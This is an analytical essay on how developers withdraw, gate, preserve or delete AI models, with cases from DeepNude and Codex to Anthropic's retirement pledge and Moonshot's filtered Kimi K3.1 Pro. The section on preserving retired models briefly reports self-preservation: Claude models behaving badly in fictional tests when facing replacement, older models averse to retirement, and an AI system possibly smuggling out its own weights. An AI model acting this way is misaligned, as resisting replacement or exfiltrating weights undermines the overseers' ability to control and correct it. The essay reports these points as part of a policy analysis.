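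Platforms can go further than the original developer by removing other people's copies. In June 2019 Vice reported on DeepNude, a $50 program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its anonymous creator withdrew it the next day but expected some copies to circulate anyway. People soon posted versions of the code on GitHub, including at least one reverse-engineered from the original program. In July GitHub removed several versions for breaking its rules on sexually obscene content.

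GitHub told Vice that it did not search for material such as DeepNude but did investigate complaints. This method works only if somebody finds and reports each copy, and the copy breaks a rule. DeepNude had one purpose, which GitHub's rules already covered. A general speech model has many lawful uses, and if the developer released it under the MIT licence, people have permission to share it.

A clear retraction may also influence well-meaning people who have a copy. Peng and colleagues consider the notice for 80 Million Tiny Images, which asked people to delete their copies, much clearer than the other two retractions. They recommend that conferences require authors to check whether a dataset has been retracted, as others have proposed for retracted papers.

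None of these studies measured whether misuse fell after a takedown. Peng and Chen and their colleagues counted papers and software projects, most of them presumably harmless, and 10a Labs counted models and applications. Vice reported GitHub's removal of the code but not what the code's users did next.

To measure a fall in misuse, researchers would need counts of incidents from before and after the takedown, and a way to tell which program was responsible. Suppose recordings made with Wren, the invented voice model, carry a watermark, and banks report 40 frauds a month with that watermark before the withdrawal and 25 after it. The fraudsters may have given up, or they may have learned to remove the watermark or switched to another program. If frauds with a rival program rose from 30 to 45 a month over the same period, the withdrawal probably shifted fraud to that program without reducing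 the total.

### Results that nobody can check

Deletion makes it harder for researchers to repeat one another's experiments, whether or not it reduces misuse. Even identifying the right version of the data can be difficult. Peng and colleagues could not tell exactly which data a paper had used in 42 of 446 cases, often because the paper did not distinguish a dataset from its derived versions. None of the 38 datasets they came across had a permanent identifier, and three had disappeared and the researchers could not find them even in web archives.

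Critics of a dataset may need access to it as much as its users do. Peng and colleagues cite Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who worried about datasets that disappear after companies have built everyday systems with them. If nobody can examine the pictures and labels, it is harder to explain why those systems treat some people badly. Crawford and Paglen wanted future researchers to have access in a form that would not continue the harm, but left open how to arrange it.

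In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined LAION-400M, a public collection of pictures and captions from the web. They found serious problems, including pornography and misogynistic material, but argued against retracting it because large companies train models on similar private collections, and LAION-400M gave outsiders a rare chance to see what such data contain. An earlier audit by Birhane and Prabhu had led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images. For LAION-400M, the three researchers instead wanted a stricter licence to discourage use outside research. The history of MS-Celeb-1M suggests that a licence alone would have done little to keep copies within research.

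Work on detecting misuse has the same problem. A laboratory building software to recognise Wren's voices can keep the recordings it made before the withdrawal, but if fraudsters start using Wren in another language, it needs the model to make new ones. It could download a copy from a stranger, as the fraudsters did, but the university's lawyers may object, and the researchers would need the original checksum to confirm that nobody had altered the file. A withdrawal that makes no arrangement for researchers can therefore hinder research on misuse more than it hinders the misuse itself.

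### The Codex shutdown

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Codex, its model for writing computer code, three days later. Codex had been available as a free trial since 2021, and OpenAI advised users to switch to GPT-3.5. Although the company was retiring an old product rather than responding to misuse, the effect on research was much the same as that of an emergency withdrawal, because OpenAI hosted the model and outsiders had no copies.

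*OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an article in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, estimated that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex. The newsletter searched the abstracts of computer science preprints for the model's name and found 96 papers. The search missed papers published elsewhere, but may have included some that only mentioned Codex.

Switching to GPT-3.5 would not have solved the problem. If a researcher repeats a Codex experiment on GPT-3.5 and gets a different result, the original paper may have been wrong or the two models may differ, and only rerunning the experiment on the exact Codex model can show which. OpenAI offered fixed versions of its newer models, but at the time it kept them for only three months, and peer review can take longer.

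Commercial users complained too. Willison (2023) argued in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* that the decision was a strategic mistake, because three days' notice made people doubt whether they could safely build on OpenAI's models just as competitors were gaining ground.

OpenAI changed its plan within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* quotes the company's reply that it had not realised how much people liked the model and would continue to support it for researchers. They could apply through its existing researcher access programme. OpenAI could reverse course so easily because it still had the weights and the computers to run them. If it had fully deleted the model, the protest could not have brought it back.

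AI Snake Oil criticised the new arrangement for gating access to Codex. Researchers did not know who would qualify, how long approval would take or how many people OpenAI would admit. Access would last only "for a limited period of time", which OpenAI did not specify. The arrangement did not cover developers who had built products on Codex.

AI Snake Oil suggested that researchers use open models such as BLOOM where they can, because they can keep their own copy. A firm can't recall those copies, which helps research because somebody can repeat an experiment years after the firm has lost interest in the model.

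### Preserving retired models

A developer can at least preserve a retired model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models it uses heavily internally. One of its reasons was that researchers still have much to learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.

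Another of Anthropic's reasons was that some users become attached to a particular model. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had also behaved badly when they faced replacement, and the company hoped that gentler retirement would make this less likely. Its most speculative reason was that models might have interests that matter morally. Anthropic therefore promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not promise to act on them.

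Keeping a model available to the public costs much more than storing its file, and Anthropic says that this cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. The pledge therefore guarantees that a model will survive, but not that anyone outside the company can use it.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, and Anthropic kept it more accessible than its pledge required. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying subscribers can still use the model on the company's website, and that others can request API access, which Anthropic said it would grant liberally. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers found it particularly interesting, and made no similar commitment for other models. As The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing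 its AI models* points out, Anthropic normally ends public access to a retired model but keeps the weights.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 15 June 2026 and Opus 4.1 on 5 August. Requests to a retired model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The company acknowledges there that researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It gives customers at least 60 days' notice, compared with the three days that Codex users had. Two months may be enough to finish an experiment, but that doesn't help someone who wants to check the result a year later.

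Some critics object to the retirements themselves. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) writes on behalf of the research group Anima Labs that many older Claude models are strongly averse to being retired, and that retiring them anyway is disrespectful and could harm the alignment of future models. The evidence is largely what the models write when questioned. Anthropic cautions that context can bias models' answers in its own retirement interviews, and the same caution applies here.

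*On model weight preservation* raises the opposite concern, that keeping a model's weights could be reckless. If a model had such dangerous abilities, for instance in making biological weapons, that Anthropic had to shut it down at once, somebody might steal the weights or an AI system might smuggle them out. The essay concludes that Anthropic should break its promise to keep the weights in that case. The published pledge makes no exception for dangerous models. Anthropic could reduce the risk by storing a retired model's weights offline, where they would be harder to steal than those of a model in daily use, but it would have to guard them for as long as the company exists.

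## Choosing between a gate and a deletion

A firm that regrets a release can delete the published files, put the model behind a gate, or leave it public. Suppose the makers of Wren, the invented voice model, learn that fraudsters use it. Speech therapists use it too, and so do laboratories that build detectors for faked voices. A sensible board could argue for any of the three responses.

### The case for deletion

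Deleting published files takes a firm an afternoon, costs almost nothing and requires nobody's permission. It needs no staff to read applications or watch logs, so even a research group of six people can do it. It also ensures that nobody can get the files from the firm again. A gate has to work every day for years, and one careless contractor can defeat it, as the Mythos Preview case showed. If a firm also destroys its own copies, nobody can steal them.

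Deletion also ends the firm's part in the harm, which can justify it even if other firms still supply similar models. This reason is stronger when the harm is worse. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. A firm whose model people use in this way can reasonably stop supplying it without first proving that doing so will reduce the total number of images.

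A firm that deletes a model remains partly responsible for the copies it has already released. Deletion is easy for the firm partly because other people bear the losses. If a laboratory loses two years of work on detecting faked voices, that loss does not appear in the firm's accounts, so a firm that wants to look decisive may delete too readily.

### The case for a gate

Some of the people who most need a dangerous model, such as Glasswing's members or the makers of voice detectors, are trying to prevent the harm it could cause. If the firm deletes the model, they lose access to it, while criminals who kept copies can still use them.

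A gate also lets the firm widen, narrow or close access as evidence comes in. Some of that evidence comes from running the gate. The firm can learn from applications who needs the model and why, and from the logs of a hosted model what people do with it. A firm that deletes everything gets no more of this evidence and cannot restore access later.

Gating a new ability gives defenders time. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Defenders have roughly that long before attackers can download something comparable. As the gap narrows, slow approvals use up more of that time.

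Gates let in some of the wrong people and turn away some of the right ones, and the firm has to keep paying for them after it has lost interest in the model. If the model has already been public, anyone can avoid the gate by downloading an existing copy, so the paperwork falls on people who care about having permission.

### The case for leaving the model public

Once thousands of people have a model, removing it mainly affects those who follow the rules. The official page is also useful because it carries the warnings, the licence and any corrected version.

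Openness also helps defenders whom no firm would think to approve. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that hardly anyone reviews, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Casper and colleagues cite the release of DeepSeek-R1, which let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the most advanced ones. Researchers without an employer can take part in such work, as can hospitals in countries that a gated programme does not serve.

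Keeping the weights private does not prevent misuse either. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) mentions an attacker who used ChatGPT to help plan the explosion of a Cybertruck outside a Trump building on 1 January. Solaiman argues that whatever makes a model easy to use, such as a chat page, helps criminals as well as researchers. Solaiman works for Hugging Face, which distributes open models, but the argument holds regardless.

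On the other side, the UK institute warns that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". How much a public model helps defenders also depends on the danger. A bank can repair a flaw it finds in its software. But when a father hears what sounds like his daughter crying on the telephone, a public copy of Wren helps him only if somebody has used it to build a detector and his telephone company has installed it.

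### A comparison with invented numbers

Simple arithmetic shows how these arguments trade off. The numbers below are invented, and harm, benefit and cost are all in thousands of dollars a year.

| Symbol | Meaning | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* | Yearly harm if the model stays public | 100 | 400 |
| *B* | Yearly research benefit if it stays public | 60 | 60 |
| *c* | Share of the harm that continues through copies | 0.7 | 0.1 |
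| *l* | Share of the remaining harm that a gate lets through | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *g* | Share of the benefit that survives under a gate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *d* | Share of the benefit that survives deletion | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *K* | Yearly cost of running the gate | 5 | 5 |

Some benefit survives deletion because researchers can still read the paper, use copies or switch to a similar model.

After a deletion, the world keeps a benefit of *dB* and suffers a harm of *cH* from the copies. Under a gate, it keeps *gB*, suffers the same *cH*, suffers a further *l*(1 − *c*)*H* from people who get through the gate wrongly, and pays *K*. The harm from copies is the same on both sides and cancels out. A gate is therefore better than deletion when

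(*g* − *d*)*B* > *l*(1 − *c*)*H* + *K*

The left side is the research that the gate saves. The right side is the harm it lets through, plus its running cost.

In the first case, many people have downloaded Wren and the harm is moderate. The gate saves 0.2 × 60 = 12 units of research. It lets through 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3 units of harm and costs 5, for a total of 8. Since 12 is more than 8, the firm should prefer the gate to deletion.

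In the second case, the harm is four times as great and the firm has noticed it before many people made copies. The gate now saves 0.4 × 60 = 24 units of research, but it lets through 0.1 × 0.9 × 400 = 36 units of harm and still costs 5, for a total of 41. Since 24 is less than 41, the firm should delete the model.

This comparison omits the option of leaving the model public, which yields *B* − *H*. Adding it changes the first result.

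| Response | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Leave public | 60 − 100 = −40 | 60 − 400 = −340 |
| Gate | 30 − 73 − 5 = −48 | 30 − 76 − 5 = −51 |
| Delete | 18 − 70 = −52 | 6 − 40 = −34 |

In the first case, leaving Wren public is the best option, followed by the gate and then deletion. The gate prevents only 27 units of harm, because copies cause most of the harm, and it reduces research by 30 units and adds 5 units of running costs. With the other numbers unchanged, the gate becomes the best option once *H* passes about 130, and deletion does once *H* passes about 233.

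Most of the value of a gate comes from building it before the release. Every total in the table is negative, so the firm would have done better never to publish the weights. If it had instead hosted Wren behind a gate from the start, there would have been no copies, and the first case would have totalled 30 − 10 − 5 = +15.

### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows *c* precisely, because the studies of surviving copies did not measure misuse. In the second case, the gate would be better than deletion if *c* were above about 0.53 and nothing else changed. But *d* rises with *c*, because the copies that serve fraudsters also serve researchers. If *d* rose to 0.3, the gate would be better only if *c* were above about 0.83. A board should therefore try a range of values. If the better option changes within that range, the board has a reason to choose a response it can reverse, such as taking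 the files down while keeping its own copy.

Averages also make rare catastrophes look the same as steady, minor harms. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster worth 100,000 units adds 100 to *H*, the same as a steady 100 units of petty fraud. A firm can notice fraud growing and change course, but by the time it notices a disaster, it is too late to prevent it. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, a fixed limit is safer than a sum in which a large enough research benefit could outweigh any risk.

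The formula also gives equal weight to a unit of benefit to a laboratory and a unit of harm to a stranger, although the laboratory chose to use Wren and the pensioner who loses her savings to a cloned voice did not. The same group can also receive both the benefit and the harm. Solaiman notes that a model which works in a language with few speakers may greatly benefit them, but misuse in that language is hard to monitor. A board could give more weight to harm to people who never agreed to the risk. If it counted such harm double in the first case, *H* would be 200 and the gate would become the best response.

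Finally, each decision affects later ones. If a firm deletes a model on vague grounds, researchers will hesitate to build on its next release, and politicians embarrassed by a model may ask the firm to delete that one too. If it leaves a plainly harmful model public, its own research groups may conclude that it won't act on theirs either. These effects are real but too uncertain to quantify.

### Microsoft's face software

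A firm can withdraw some functions of a product and put others behind a gate. In June 2022 Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* that it would do both with the face analysis software on its Azure cloud. It would withdraw from general use the functions that inferred a person's emotional state, gender and age, and details such as a smile, hair or makeup. Customers would have to apply to use the functions that identified people.

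Microsoft had found no agreement on what an emotion is, and no link between expression and feeling that held across regions, groups of people and uses. Biometric Update quotes Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, on these problems and on heightened privacy concerns. Vetting customers would not have solved the scientific problem, because an approved employer who used the software to judge whether job applicants were enthusiastic would have got the same doubtful answer as an unapproved one.

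The objection to face recognition is different because it can work well, but its danger depends on who uses it and on whom, so an application form that asks about purpose makes sense. The choice between gating and deletion is less clear for age or hair, which software can often estimate reasonably well. Microsoft justified removing those features by citing the risk of misuse, including discrimination and the unfair refusal of services.

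New customers had to apply immediately, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023 to get approval or stop. Anyone could still use face detection, which finds faces and detects things like blur or glasses. Microsoft also kept the retired functions in its own app for blind people, Seeing AI. Microsoft could give a year's notice and make this exception because it hosted the software. The exception is easier to defend than general access, since a wrong guess about a smile harms the app's user much less than it might harm a job applicant.

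Under the same policy, Microsoft also required approval for all its speaker recognition and for the professional features of Custom Neural Voice, which creates a synthetic version of a particular person's voice. The policy came out of a two-year review that produced a 27-page standard for responsible AI (Fortune, 2022). Microsoft therefore already required an application for voice imitation three years before its research arm published VibeVoice for anyone to download, though it released VibeVoice as research rather than as a cloud product.

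### Preset voices in VibeVoice-Realtime

Microsoft chose more carefully which parts of its next speech model to release. VibeVoice-Realtime, which it published in December 2025, starts speaking about 0.3 seconds after it receives text. Anyone can download the weights, but users have to choose from voices that Microsoft supplies as embeddings, lists of numbers that describe how a speaker sounds.

To make an embedding from a new recording, a user needs the acoustic tokenizer, which converts sound into numbers and back. Microsoft's model card, *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B*, says the team removed this component so that users could not create embeddings themselves. The team presumably removed only the half that takes in recordings, because the model needs the other half to produce sound. People who want a different voice have to contact the team. Microsoft has also added voices in nine more languages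 and 11 styles of English, which reduces the need to ask.

The missing half of the tokenizer should be harder to replace than the missing code in DialoGPT. A programmer can rewrite a short piece of code, but trained weights have to be retrained or found elsewhere. VibeVoice-1.5B, which Microsoft left public, may supply them, since it compresses sound at the same rate. It can also already imitate a voice from a recording, so a fraudster can use that model instead, and the restriction achieves little for Microsoft. A firm that has not yet released a voice model could gain much more from the same restriction.

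The arrangement suits Wren fairly well. Most people who want a lesson or a story read aloud do not need a particular voice. For a patient who is losing their own voice and wants to keep it, the firm could check their consent and make the embedding. Microsoft invites such requests but gives no criteria for granting them, and a larger programme would need criteria.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to remove a dangerous ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model with about 2.8 trillion weights, before anyone could download the model. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October 2026. It published the weights on 4 November under a licence that lets people modify and redistribute them, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports.

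Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

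Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each task involved a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code with the usual defences switched on.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33 per cent |
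| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5 per cent |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0 per cent |

The figure for Kimi K3 comes from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The removal took away 9.5 points, about a sixth of the new model's gain over the old one. The reduction is modest, and the released model can still exploit most of the flaws in the test.

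One likely reason is that Moonshot started with a model that was already trained. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, as attacking software is to defending it.

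Moonshot says that it does not want its open weights to push hacking ability beyond what any model can already do, and that K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. The main question is whether closed models are the right comparison. They come with filters and logs, and an attacker who can't get past those will compare K3.1 Pro with other downloadable models. It adds a lot to what those can do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K3 was already better at exploiting flaws than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for such work in June. Defenders without access to closed models gain just as much, and Moonshot argues that such abilities should spread gradually. It also published the comparison that lets others criticise it, which few developers have done.

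Filtering seems to work better when a developer can leave out an entire field. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites research in which undoing such filtering took orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing other safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that one filter sharply reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats, but the filtering OpenAI tried on gpt-oss had little effect.

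Filtering also removes some useful knowledge. The successful filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, but it discarded many harmless documents. *DETER* (2026) explains that the same documents often teach both wanted and unwanted skills, so stricter filtering removes more of both. It proposes keeping the data and interrupting ordinary training at regular intervals with steps that suppress the unwanted ability.

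*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) comes closest to combining a gate with a deletion. The method trains a core model and a separate part that holds one subject. In a demonstration with very simple stories, the complete model wrote about a boy who climbs into a buried spaceship, while the core alone wrote about a dancing broomstick and a robot. A firm could publish the core and host the complete model for verified researchers. The firm would have to show that the method works on harder material than simple stories, and that users cannot easily teach the core what it lacks.

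Developers could also use these methods for censorship. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a developer who can filter out weapons research can filter out a historical event or a political viewpoint in the same way. Filtering happens before release, so users may never learn what is missing. A developer can reduce this worry by publishing a general description of what it removed, along with test results like Moonshot's.

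### Questions for a review board

A board deciding whether to gate or delete a model could ask the following questions in order. At least one board member should come from outside the research group, because the group has its own work to defend.

1. Does a law or an order already require something? If so, the firm has to comply, and the board decides only what the order leaves open.
2. Is serious harm happening now? If it is, close the demo and take the files down today, keep a secure copy, and continue with the questions afterwards. A day's delay may mean thousands more copies.
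3. Does the problem lie in the model or in some of its users? If the model gives everyone unreliable results, as Microsoft concluded about emotion inference, a gate will not help. Repair the model or retire it.
4. Can the firm separate the dangerous ability from the rest? If so, it may be able to publish the rest, after testers have tried to restore what it removed.
5. How much of the harm would continue through copies? Look for re-uploads, check whether they work, and write down a low and a high estimate.
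6. Who would lose access, and what could they use instead? Ask them, including people with disabilities and laboratories that study the misuse.
7. Can the firm run a gate properly for as long as researchers will need it? This means naming the staff, the budget and someone to hear appeals. If it can't, it should look for another organisation to host the model before it considers deletion.
8. Which response comes out best with both the low and the high estimates, and would the board still accept it if the worst plausible misuse occurred? If the estimates disagree, prefer the response that the firm can reverse.
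9. What evidence would change the decision, and when will the board look at it again? Record both in the public notice, with a date.
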